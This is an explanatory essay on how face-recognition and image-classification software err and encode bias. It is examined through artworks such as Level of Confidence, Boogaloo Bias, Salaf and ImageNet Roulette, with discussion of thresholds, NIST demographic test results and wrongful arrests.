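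Lozano-Hemmer (2025) describes the display in *Level of Confidence*, a manual for museums that want to show the work. When nobody is there, the screen shows a grid of the students' portraits and zooms in on one at a time. When a visitor steps up to the webcam, their picture appears at the lower left, with a box and white tracking lines over the face, and the student they most resemble appears at the lower right. Information about the match appears at the top, including a percentage, the "level of confidence" of the title.

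The visitor is never one of the students, so the piece "will always fail to make a positive match", as Lozano-Hemmer puts it. He wants the search to continue anyway, and the public's faces to overlap with the students'. He says armies and police forces typically use the same algorithms to look for suspects, while he uses them to look for victims of a crime in which police took part.

Anyone can download the software for free, and programmers can replace the portraits. Lozano-Hemmer suggests a version that searches for missing Indigenous women in Canada. The work has been exhibited more than 60 times, in places from Ciudad Juárez to Seoul. Money from its sales goes to the affected community, for example as scholarships for new students at the college.

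### Why there is always a closest face

The work uses three algorithms, Eigen, Fisher and LBPH, which are also included in OpenCV. All three treat a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values, which makes it a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The crudest way to recognise a face is to find the stored picture whose point is nearest to that of the new picture.

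Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, shortened the list of numbers needed to describe a face. Their program finds the patterns, called "eigenfaces", in which the stored faces differ most. It describes each face as the average face plus some amount of each pattern. According to OpenCV's *FaceRecognizer*, a reference page for programmers, 80 patterns should almost always be enough, so 80 amounts replace 10,000 pixels. Two faces are close if their amounts are similar.

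This method's weakness is that lighting often causes the largest differences between pictures. A picture of someone lit from the left can end up closer to a picture of a stranger lit from the left than to one of the same person lit from the right. In *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) addressed this by telling the program which pictures show the same person. Their method looks for patterns that vary a lot between people but little between pictures of one person. For 43 students, it describes each face with at most 42 numbers. It needs several pictures of each person, because a single picture can't show how much someone's appearance changes. In a small OpenCV experiment on an easy collection of faces, both methods needed about eight pictures per person to do well, and that many may be hard to find for a memorial to people who have disappeared.

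LBPH, short for local binary patterns histograms, compares small details of faces. The program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for every neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for every darker one. The eight digits form one of 256 codes, which roughly describe an edge, a spot or a flat patch. The program then divides the face into a grid, usually eight cells by eight, counts the codes in each cell and compares the counts with those of the stored faces. Brightening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the codes, because the order of bright and dark stays the same, but a shadow across half the face changes the codes along its edge.

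However the distance $d$ is calculated, the last step is the same. For a visitor $x$ and stored students $s_1$ to $s_{43}$, the program reports the student with the smallest distance:

$$\text{match} = \arg\min_{i \in \{1,\dots,43\}} d(x, s_i)$$

The program picks the student with the smallest of the 43 numbers, so it names a student as the match for anyone, and even for a patch of wallpaper that the tracker has mistaken for a face.

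For these algorithms to answer "nobody", a programmer has to set a threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. OpenCV's default threshold is the largest number the program can store, so it rejects no one. *Why Does FaceRecognizers predict function return 1.79769e+308 as distance* (Z3non, 2016), a post on OpenCV's help forum, describes showing LBPH an unknown face. The software returned the name of the closest match, at a distance of 136.55. With a threshold of 130, it would have returned "unknown".

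OpenCV's documentation calls this distance "confidence", although a smaller number means a better match. To display it as a percentage, somebody has to choose a scale. A distance of 60 becomes a 40% match on a scale where 100 means no resemblance, and an 80% match on a scale that runs to 300. Neither figure is the probability that the visitor is the missing student, which is zero. Commercial products have the same problem. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities, and notes that some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000.

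The researchers who invented these methods could always pick the nearest face because they assumed the person was among the stored pictures. Belhumeur and colleagues defined the task as naming people in new pictures "from the same group of people" as the stored ones. Lozano-Hemmer used the same method without requiring that people belong to the stored group.

His claim about police and military use is harder to assess, since he gives no example of a force that used these algorithms. Leading systems now use deep neural networks and work far better. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes hiding his 2004 portrait among pictures of 12 million other people. Current software put it at the top of the list even when the search picture showed his head turned by 90 degrees. He thinks a search will succeed every time under certain conditions, including a recent leading algorithm, a reasonable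 picture and another photograph of the same person in the database. *Level of Confidence* does not meet the last condition, because its database has no photographs of its visitors. A better algorithm would give visitors lower scores, but without a threshold it would still show each of them a student.

### A dance film as a list of suspects

Gradecki and Curry, who teach at Northeastern University in Boston, made their work for a 2021 exhibition at Science Gallery Detroit. Its supposed purpose is to find members of the Boogaloo Bois, an anti-police militia that grew out of jokes on the message board 4chan and has appeared at both left-wing and right-wing protests in the United States since January 2020. The militia takes its name from the 1984 film *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*, so the system looks for members by comparing people with the film's characters, as Curry and Gradecki (2022) explain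 in *Boogaloo Bias*. All its matches are false, because even a correct one would identify an actor from the film rather than a militia member.

Visitors stand in front of a security camera and see which characters they resemble. The character may change when they turn their head or change expression. People can also upload pictures to a website, and the artists run the system on footage of protests. The system returns every match and highlights those above 80%. Curry and Gradecki write that they chose this figure because police often leave their software at an 80% default to get more leads, although some companies recommend 95% to 99%. Grba describes the work as optimised to return as many suspects as possible, whereas ordinary systems aim to reduce uncertainty. He also contrasts its sarcasm with Lozano-Hemmer's solemn tone.

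The 80% threshold makes the work resemble a police system, but the two may not be equally strict. Developers use different scoring scales, so a threshold of 80% in the artists' software could falsely match many more or many fewer strangers than 80% in Amazon's.

A less noticed part of the work comes closer to testing the software, by comparing two network diagrams of the film's characters, the kind police draw to show who associates with whom. The artists drew one by hand from the plot, and generated the other by counting how often the software recognised two characters in the same frame. *Boogaloo Bias*, a catalogue entry from the computer graphics organisation SIGGRAPH, reports that the strongest links are the same in both diagrams, but that the automatic one adds many spurious connections. Anyone who has watched the film can check this. The comparison also shows that a false match can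 give someone a set of false acquaintances as well as the wrong name.

Curry and Gradecki satirize a practice they call "brute forcing". When police have no usable picture of a suspect, they sometimes search with a different picture. The artists rely on *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 Georgetown Law study, which found "no rules when it comes to what images police can submit". Officers had used hand-drawn sketches, computer images made from sketches, and photographs of celebrities said to resemble a suspect.

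Sketches and celebrity photographs lead to wrong matches for different reasons. The software wasn't built for sketches, and poor input can produce a high score for the wrong person. Grother shows this happening with a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels. A publicity photograph of a film star is sharp and well lit, so the software may correctly return the people in the database who look most like the star. The mistake happened earlier, when an officer chose the star for resembling the suspect and assumed that people who look like the star would also look like the suspect. No accuracy test would detect this mistake, because the algorithm worked correctly.

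*Boogaloo Bias* satirizes police searches that use a celebrity's photo in place of a suspect's. Like those searches, it uses clear pictures of the wrong people. It exaggerates, though, because the film's cast is connected to the militia only by a name. A witness who says that a thief looked like a certain actor gives the police some information, and a search based on it probably does better than chance.

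Some of the publicity exaggerates more than the work does. Northeastern University's *Boogaloo Bias* (2023) says that facial recognition doesn't succeed at identifying suspects, which is hard to reconcile with Grother's experiment with 12 million faces. The software often succeeds when the right person is in the database, but the artists built a system whose database can't contain the right person.

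### What a threshold does

Police databases contain many more than 43 faces, and the threshold matters more in a larger database. Let $f$ be the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and $N$ the number of faces in the database. A search for someone who isn't in the database produces $N \times f$ false matches on average. If there is one false match per million comparisons and the database holds a million faces, each such search produces an average of one false match, or ten for a group with ten times the false match rate.

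The average hides how often a search goes wrong at all. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

which is about 63% at one per million and more than 99.99% at ten per million. NIST cautions that some search programs don't simply make $N$ separate comparisons, so their errors have to be measured directly.

The figure of ten also assumes that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. Strangers of the same sex, age and origin get higher scores against each other than against anyone else, and NIST measures false match rates on such pairs. If the group makes up a tenth of the database, a member is compared with 100,000 similar strangers, and the expected number of false matches falls to about one. When police arrest and photograph a group more often, their database holds more of its faces, so its members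 run a higher risk of a false match even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases the number of guilty people the search misses. What it does to the gap between groups is less obvious. As an illustration, suppose that the scores of strangers follow a bell curve and that group B's curve lies half a standard deviation above group A's:

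| Threshold | False matches in group A | False matches in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 210 | 5 |
| Higher | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 95,000 | 10 |

The higher threshold protects nearly everyone in both groups but doubles the ratio between them, so the ratio means little without the underlying rates. NIST notes that a system normally applies one threshold to all searches because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture. Separate thresholds would require the software to guess each person's race first, which is a face analysis task with its own errors.

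Both artworks show visitors that a face match can be worthless, but neither measures whether false matches are more common for some groups than others. *Level of Confidence* gives every visitor a false match, so its error rate is 100% for every group. In *Boogaloo Bias*, the share of visitors who score above 80% may well differ between groups, and a gallery could in principle count them. But the system saves no images or information, which protects visitors but leaves no data to compare.

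### How far false match rates differ

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. One motive for the test was that people were citing Gender Shades as evidence against face matching.

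The study found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In good-quality photos from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men, though sex mattered less than race. Children and the elderly had more false matches than middle-aged people.

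Failures to recognise the same person in two pictures varied much less, usually by a factor below three, and followed a different pattern. Among the mugshots, African Americans and white people had the fewest such failures. So the typical algorithm was relatively good at recognising Black Americans across two pictures, but relatively likely to mistake them for someone else. According to Grother and colleagues, most reports counted only missed matches, a measure that would have made the software look fair to Black Americans.

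Many algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which reversed the usual result. This is probably because the developers trained their software on more East Asian faces. The result is good evidence against the idea that some groups' faces are inherently harder to tell apart.

Campaigners less often quote the study's finding that some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. NIST (2019) summarised this as the most equitable algorithms also ranking among the most accurate. A police force can therefore reduce the gap by buying a different product. It would still have to test that product on its own pictures, because the companies had sent NIST prototypes that were not necessarily on sale.

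Six years later, the range was still wide. In its current search test, which it described in December 2025, NIST uses pictures of about 650,000 people to search a database of about 350,000 people. In the examples it highlights, false alarms are about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as frequent for West African women. Another algorithm keeps every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women.

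Those ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more than three times as many chances to produce a false match within her own group. If nearly all false matches come from a person's own group, a rough correction lowers the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60. The database holds only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50, close to the East Asian one.

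A chart that Grother presented in June 2026 avoids the problem by comparing pairs of faces. For men aged 20 to 35 and one verification algorithm, it gives a false match rate of about 1 in 24,000 between two men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 between two born in Ghana. If a police force used that algorithm at the same threshold to search a database of 1,000 young men from the suspect's country, then by the formula above, an innocent Polish man would have a 4% chance of matching at least one of them, and an innocent Ghanaian man a 48% chance. A force with a large database would need a stricter threshold than this one, which NIST set for comparing two faces.

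### From a list of candidates to an arrest

NIST tests the algorithms that companies submit, while Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the search that officers were using in 2025. The laboratory found a gap between white subjects and Black and Asian subjects that follows the same pattern as NIST's results for American mugshots. At the lower setting, the search almost never returned a wrong match for white subjects, so a police force that tried it mostly on white people could easily conclude that it was safe.

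Many investigations use no threshold. Grother gives an example of eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the reviewer receives one face, and with a threshold of zero, all eight. Grother and colleagues point out that at zero the false positive rate is 100%, because a search for a person who isn't in the database still returns its full list, say 50 faces. *Level of Confidence* also works this way, but an investigative search returns a longer list, which a detective reviews.

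They argue that in such searches, differences between groups in the algorithm's false match rate are "immaterial", and that what matters is how well people judge the candidates. That may go slightly too far, because even though everyone's list is equally long, if the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers in one group, the wrong faces on that group's lists may also be more convincing. The human check is not a strong safeguard either. The same study cites evidence that people compare unfamiliar faces poorly, even without time pressure, and that their performance varies with their own race and sex and those of the person in the picture.

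Gaps in accuracy between groups affect the public more directly when software raises alarms by itself. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face matching to spot alleged shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that staff confronted customers, mostly in non-white neighbourhoods, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators noted higher false match rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and in 2023 they banned the company from using the technology for five years.

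As of March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. In one of the nine cases, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

The match is partly to blame because it brought Woodruff into the case. It also made the next mistake easier, since a search returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and an officer who then compares the faces will tend to see a resemblance. A stricter threshold might have removed her from the results, but it might also have removed the real carjacker. The police work is more to blame. Face searches routinely return wrong candidates, so somebody has to check them against the other evidence,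 and in this case the footage was enough to rule her out.

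## Nouf Aljowaysir and pictures from outside the West

An image classifier tends to go wrong when a picture shows something that was rare in its training set or isn't on its list of labels. Nouf Aljowaysir, a Saudi-born artist in Brooklyn who moved to the United States at 13, ran into this problem in 2020 when she tried to use vision software to learn about her family.

As Aljowaysir recounts in *Absent Intelligence*, she began by interviewing her mother, who traced the family back to the nineteenth century, through migrations between the Arabian Peninsula and what is now Iraq. The family had almost no photographs of that past, so she searched museum archives for pictures from the same places and decades. She found photographs by Gertrude Bell, a British explorer and archaeologist who recorded Bedouin life in northern Arabia and southern Iraq. She also used the Getty Museum's Ken and Jenny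 Jacobson Orientalist Photography Collection, in which European photographers posed people dancing or smoking hookahs.

### "Soldier", "army" and "Samurai"

Aljowaysir ran these pictures through software that labels what a photograph shows. It labelled Bedouin figures "soldier", "army" and "military uniform", and failed to recognise many veiled women as women. According to an artist's statement on the digital art site Gazell.io, *Nouf Aljowaysir*, the software also gave the label "Samurai" to an Iraqi sheikh in a 1909 photograph by Bell. Other pictures got Western or South Asian labels.

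Thoughtworks Arts' *Salaf*, a page from the residency programme where Aljowaysir did this work, reports that the software assigned high confidence to its labels. That confidence would mean little if the software could only choose from a fixed set of labels.

It is hard to tell how common the errors were. Thoughtworks Arts reports military labels on most of the Bedouin pictures, while Aljowaysir's essay reports them on "several" of Bell's photographs. Neither account names the software or gives a count.

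### Cutting out the figures

Aljowaysir had hoped to generate pictures of her family's past. After seeing the labels, she removed the people from the archive instead. For *Salaf* (Arabic for "ancestors"), she used U-2 Net, a program normally used to isolate the main figure in a photograph. She deleted the figure and kept the background, which left a white silhouette in the middle of each scene.

Gazelli Art House's *Salaf (Ancestors) series* puts the collection at about 6,000 colonial photographs. Aljowaysir calls it an "absent dataset" and intends it to train AI that won't reproduce orientalist stereotypes.

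She tried this herself in *Ancestral Seeds* (2025), using StyleGAN2, an image generator in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from the pictures in the training set. In an interview with the arts magazine Canvas, she describes how the generated figures take on the stereotypical poses of colonial photography, and says she wants to show that AI can relearn colonial patterns. These poses undercut the stated purpose of the dataset, because deleting a woman's face and clothes leaves her outline, which still shows how the photographer told her to sit. *Ancestral Seeds* is more interesting because it tests the idea behind *Salaf* and reveals a flaw in it.

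The Schirn Kunsthalle Frankfurt showed *Salaf* in *The World Through AI*, a large exhibition from the Jeu de Paume in Paris that ran in Frankfurt from 11 June to 6 September 2026. The work was in a section called "Colonial Logics, Decolonial AI". The Schirn describes the silhouettes as figures from Bell's photographs, but Aljowaysir writes that she cut them from the Getty collection.

The evidence of misreading is in the labels on Bell's photographs. The museum also claims that replacing the figures with silhouettes demonstrates that systems trained on biased datasets cannot correctly interpret pictures of non-Western cultures. The silhouettes don't demonstrate this, because the artist chose to remove the people and U-2 Net had to find them first. A visitor who saw only the white shapes could easily conclude that the software had overlooked everybody.

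### Answering the narrator

*Ana Min Wein? (Where Am I From?)* (2022) is a 12-minute film in which Aljowaysir talks to an AI narrator about her origins. The narrator has a British accent, according to *Where Am I From?*, a page from the Amsterdam documentary festival IDFA. Kaganskiy writes in *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* that Aljowaysir shows it old family photos, desert landscapes, women in abayas, and men in white thawb robes and pink and white headscarves. The system keeps misidentifying them, and she responds by telling it her family's story.

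Aljowaysir told Canvas that audiences sometimes laugh as the narrator guesses at where she comes from. It is unclear how much of the dialogue is raw software output. In her description for Lumen Prize's *Moving Image Award Winner 2023*, she calls the narrator an "AI character", which suggests that she shaped its part. The film is therefore weaker evidence about software than the labelled photographs are. But it includes her mother's account of the family, and Aljowaysir says nothing online taught her more.

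### Why a Bedouin might become a soldier

In 1854 Photography's *Nouf Aljowaysir highlights AI’s shortcomings in the SWANA region*, Aljowaysir explains that European photographers gave the archives a colonial slant and American media gave the software another, "saturated with the language of the War on Terror". If most pictures of Arab men in a training set came from war reporting, a classifier could well learn to associate their clothes with armies. In her essay, Aljowaysir says only that the labels "potentially" suggest this.

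News from Iraq does not easily explain the label "samurai". A more likely explanation is that the software had learned from very few pictures of men in Arab robes and applied the closest label it had. The South Asian labels also support this explanation, while "military uniform" fits both. The age of the pictures may matter too, since many of the century-old photographs of men online are probably of soldiers. Running pictures of European farmers from 1909 through the same software would help separate the effect of age from that of region.

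Three years before Aljowaysir's experiment, researchers at Google had found a similar mistake in pictures of weddings. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, first estimated where the pictures in two popular training sets came from:

| Country | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | more than 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
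| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images sample. The shares are rough, because the researchers could identify where only about 2 million of its 9 million pictures came from, and a smaller proportion of ImageNet's. But China and India, the world's two most populous countries, would still be badly underrepresented if their shares were several times larger.

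The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour, though it labelled some "academic gown" or "vestment". Wedding clothes can therefore be labelled as armour without any influence from war reporting, so scarcity is a serious alternative to Aljowaysir's explanation of the military labels.

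Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of each picture the classifier had relied on most. In every case they examined, the map highlighted the face, whereas it should have highlighted the clothes if the classifier had mistaken embroidery for chain mail. Such maps are only a rough guide, but the men's faces may have contributed to the label.

Their test may also have understated the problem. The people in Hyderabad found pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so a picture of a bridegroom was unlikely to get into the test if the search engine didn't recognise him as one.

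### When the archive is the problem

Developers can fix a shortage of recent pictures by collecting more, but for pictures of the past they would have to use what already exists. Lehnert & Landrock, a studio in Tunis and later Cairo, produced many of the photographs in the Getty collection. According to Aljowaysir, it often retitled its pictures for the European market, reassigned the sitters' ethnicities and altered their features. A classifier trained on those captions would learn the studio's false labels. Buying from local photographers wouldn't have solved this problem, because some studios in Beirut, Jerusalem and Cairo followed the same conventions to meet the same demand.

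The archives probably don't explain the label "soldier", though. They supplied the pictures Aljowaysir tested, but there is no sign that the software was trained on them. A system trained on them would be more likely to overuse the labels "dancer" and "hookah smoker".

### Soap in Nepal

Old photographs of people are a difficult test for software. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested software on recent pictures of household objects, which ought to be easier. The pictures came from Dollar Street, a project whose photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

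The Facebook researchers tested the commercial services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM in February 2019, along with a network trained on public data. They used 20,455 pictures in 117 categories. They counted a picture as correctly identified if a human judge accepted any of the system's top five labels.

All six systems were less accurate on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia or Burkina Faso than for the United States. Facebook's own system produced a similar map.

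All six systems mistook soap in a picture from a home in Nepal for food, with guesses including cheese, bread, a burger and turmeric. For soap in a British bathroom, IBM's service returned "soap dispenser", while the other commercial services returned labels such as "sink" and "bathroom accessory". Most of these services hadn't identified the soap there either, but they had recognised the bathroom, a clue that is missing when the soap is in a home without one.

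Rich and poor homes are mostly in different countries, so the apparent effect of income might have been an effect of geography. The researchers tested 2,221 pictures from India alone and found that accuracy still rose with income. A model trained on many Indian pictures could therefore still do poorly on pictures from poor Indian homes if its training pictures came from well-off ones.

DeVries and colleagues also blame the use of English. Dataset builders usually start with a list of English nouns and search the web for each one, as ImageNet's builders did. A search for "wedding" on the photo site Flickr brought up very different pictures from a search for the Hindi word, and some clothes and household items have no English name.

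Part of the measured gap comes from Dollar Street's labels, which sometimes name what an object is for. A picture from a poorer home filed under "refrigerator" may show pots and pans used to keep things cool. Software that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it has identified the object correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by giving each picture two descriptions, so a straw mat filed under "bed" is described as both an "object used for sleeping" and a "straw mat".

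### Whether the gap has narrowed

Image recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, but mostly on the kinds of pictures used in standard tests. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that models had improved 2.5 times as much on standard tests as on pictures from around the world. It also found that the best models of the time had nearly tripled the performance gap between regions.

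Vision-language models, which learn from pictures with captions, can compare a picture with any text, so they don't need a fixed list of labels. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a widely applicable part of such models that converts pictures into numbers. Its developers trained it on several languages to make it more culturally diverse, which is close to what DeVries and colleagues had recommended. Its accuracy on Dollar Street was 55.2%, up from 52.1% for the previous version of the same size. When the developers broke the results down by income, they found very minor benefits or none.

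These percentages look worse than those from 2019 because the test was harder. In 2019, human judges accepted a result if any of five guesses was right, while the newer test used its own mapping of Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet labels. Only the differences within each test are informative.

*STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well models handle unfamiliar pictures, found the same pattern in a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street images. Better models improved accuracy by roughly the same proportion for all income groups, so richer households gained more percentage points. For example, if accuracy rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55% for poor homes and from 70% to 77% for rich ones, the gap grows from 20 points to 22.

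On this evidence, the software has improved for everyone, but the income gap has not closed. The evidence doesn't cover the large chat models of late 2026, which may do better.

More data can help. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that training on 100 billion examples improved results little further on many Western-centred tests, but more on tests of cultural diversity. They also found that filtering the data for quality can reduce the data's cultural diversity. Developers often use an existing model to discard pictures that don't seem to match their captions. If that model mistakes Nepali soap for cheese, it may discard a correctly captioned picture of the soap, leaving the next model with one fewer example to learn from.

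### What an archive adds to a benchmark

DeVries and colleagues could measure a gap because they had an agreed label for every picture and similar numbers of pictures from each income level. Aljowaysir reported only the labels that struck her, so *Salaf* can't show whether the software would call a Bedouin a soldier more often than it would a Bavarian farmer, or whether a newer version has stopped doing so.

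But labeling a Bedouin a "soldier", like labeling Sojourner Truth a "gentleman", is worse than an error count can show, because it repeats a stereotype about the person in the picture. An accuracy score also depends on whether the labels it is checked against are right. Aljowaysir titled one of the emptied photographs *Salaf #74: Man in Arab costume*. On a test built from such titles, a classifier that answered "Arab costume" would be marked correct, but nobody would learn who the man was or whether the clothes were his.

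A benchmark can only include pictures that somebody took. Photographers for Dollar Street could visit homes that other datasets had missed, but nobody can now photograph Aljowaysir's ancestors. She writes that people in the Gulf often passed on family and women's history orally rather than in formal archives. A language model can't learn these oral accounts until somebody writes them down.

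## ImageNet Roulette and its labels for people

Viewers of *Salaf* can't trace the label "soldier" back to the pictures the software learned it from, but for about ten years anyone could look up ImageNet's labels on a public website, along with the photographs filed under each one. In September 2019, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen launched *ImageNet Roulette*, an online app that applied ImageNet's labels for people to any portrait a visitor uploaded. The press soon credited the app with getting 600,000 pictures deleted, but it probably didn't cause the deletion.

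### A dictionary turned into pictures

ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet puts words with the same meaning in one entry, such as "dogsled" and "dog sleigh", and arranges the entries in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. A dictionary needs to include insults, and defining "loser" doesn't insult anybody. The insults became a problem in 2009, when computer scientists used WordNet's nouns as labels for photographs. According to Yang and colleagues, the ImageNet team dropped any entry that WordNet marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur", but plenty of insults had no such mark.

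The team then searched for each noun on several image search engines, along with related terms and translations. Search engines of the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was right. To remove the rest, the team hired more than 50,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check over 160 million candidate pictures. A worker got one label, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed the thing. A picture entered ImageNet once enough workers had clicked on it, and labels that were harder to recognize in a picture required more agreement.

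The workers selected pictures for labels they were given. The BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* wrongly describes them as assigning the tags. A careful worker would have rejected every picture for "loser", but people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows something. In Sharlach (2020), *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, Kaiyu Yang, the study's lead author, says that workers feel pressure to select some pictures and tend to pick distinctive or stereotypical ones.

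The size of the project made this worse. The average label had about 7,300 candidate pictures. If each worker clicked on 40% of them at random, and a picture needed clicks from five workers out of five, about 75 would still get through ($0.4^5 \times 7300$). Real workers share stereotypes, so they would agree more often than random clicking predicts, and the pictures they agreed on would be more slanted.

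The finished ImageNet collection had 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 labels. Of these labels, 2,832 were for people, and they covered about 8% of the pictures. One of the labels for people was "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and the pictures under it included a child in sunglasses.

### From an upload to a label

Leif Ryge, who worked in Paglen's studio, wrote the app's software. On the app's page, *ImageNet Roulette* (2019), Crawford and Paglen explain that it used a neural network trained only on ImageNet's categories for people. They left out proper nouns and any category with fewer than 100 pictures. They say over 2,500 labels remained, while Barber (2019) gives the number as 2,395 in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*.

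When someone uploaded a picture, the app ran a face detector and sent any face to the network, which chose a label. The app then returned the picture with a green box around the face and the label in the corner. If the detector found no face, the app sent the whole picture to the network. The network had labels only for people, so it applied them even when users uploaded pictures of their pets.

Many of the network's labels may have been guesses. If Ryge trained it on whole pictures, as the description implies, it learned to recognise skiers partly from snow and trumpeters partly from trumpets. It then assigned each person one of 2,500 categories from the face alone.

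Crawford and Paglen trained the app only on ImageNet's images of people, cropped the faces and forced an answer every time, so their claim that it lets the training set "speak for itself" understates their own part. An app that could also answer "none of these" would have produced far fewer insults. Sebastian Schmieg's *Decisive Camera* had also forced absurd labels on pictures, but he chose the categories himself and visitors knew the labels were a joke. The labels in *ImageNet Roulette* came from a dataset that researchers were using in earnest, and the app could return "slattern" only because ImageNet contained it.

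### What people were called

Some of the labels were reasonable. Smithsonian Magazine reports that ImageNet Roulette labelled John F. Kennedy a "politician" and the television journalist Diane Sawyer a "newsreader". Others were merely odd. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reports that an editor at the technology site The Verge got "pipe smoker" and "flight attendant". Barber got "psycholinguist" once and "cipher", meaning a nobody, another time. The BBC's list includes "spree killer" and "Batman", which probably means a British army officer's servant rather than the superhero, since the artists had removed proper nouns.

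ImageNet Roulette also gave people offensive labels. The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes how Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American man, uploaded a smiling photograph and got "wrongdoer" and "offender". According to Silicon Republic, the reporter Julia Carrie Wong got two slurs for East Asian people. Ruiz reproduces a tweet from a user who got "Black", "Black African" or one of two obsolete racial terms for every picture he tried.

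The ImageNet team later judged 438 of the 2,832 labels for people offensive, so an app that picked labels at random would have returned an offensive one about 15% of the time. Kima's label could have been chance. A BuzzFeed News reporter was labeled "first offender". *How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes tweets by an artist who got the same label. The app first called him a "swot, grind, nerd, wonk, dweeb", then a "rape suspect" when he took off his glasses, and a "first offender" when he rearranged his hair and smiled. Nobody counted whether Black users got criminal labels more often than white users did, so these examples can't settle that question.

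The network had evidently learned to connect some faces with some racial labels, since random labeling would hardly ever give Wong a slur for her own ethnicity and wouldn't keep giving a Black man words for Black people. Wong writes that people usually take her for any ethnicity but Chinese, so in a sense the software identified her ethnicity better than they do. The slur may even have been the right answer by ImageNet's standard, and an accuracy test would then have counted it as correct. This is a clear case of category prejudice, because a more accurate network would have produced such labels more reliably.

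BuzzFeed News also traced the hierarchy's path to "first offender", which runs from "person" to "bad person", "wrongdoer, offender", "convict" and finally "first offender". Whoever arranged these entries classified everyone with a conviction as a bad person, and ImageNet adopted the arrangement along with the words.

### What people did with their labels

At one point the app was producing more than 100,000 labels an hour. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) studied tweets about the app. It was one of their four cases of "user-driven audits", in which ordinary users test a system and publish what they find. They collected 2,813 relevant tweets by 2,286 people, with a peak of 617 on 18 September 2019. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets from the four cases by hand, then trained a program on them to sort the rest.

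| What the tweet did | Share of *ImageNet Roulette* tweets |
|---|---|
| Showed a result or other evidence | 52.4% |
| Spread the word, for example by linking to an article | 30.6% |
| Reacted emotionally | 13.3% |
| Added social, technical or cultural context | 3.3% |
| Suggested why the software behaved as it did | 0.1% |

The last figure represents about four tweets. The program misclassified roughly one tweet in eight, so the true number could easily be several times higher, but explanations were clearly rare.

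There was also little discussion. About 86% of the users posted only once, and the typical conversation was a single tweet. One user who got "clown, buffoon, goof" wrote that "it's like they've known me all my life". In another of the four cases, people suspected that Twitter's automatic cropping favoured lighter faces. Many tested it with the faces of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, which they moved around to rule out other causes. That case averaged nearly 13 tweets per conversation, compared with 1.3 for *ImageNet Roulette*.

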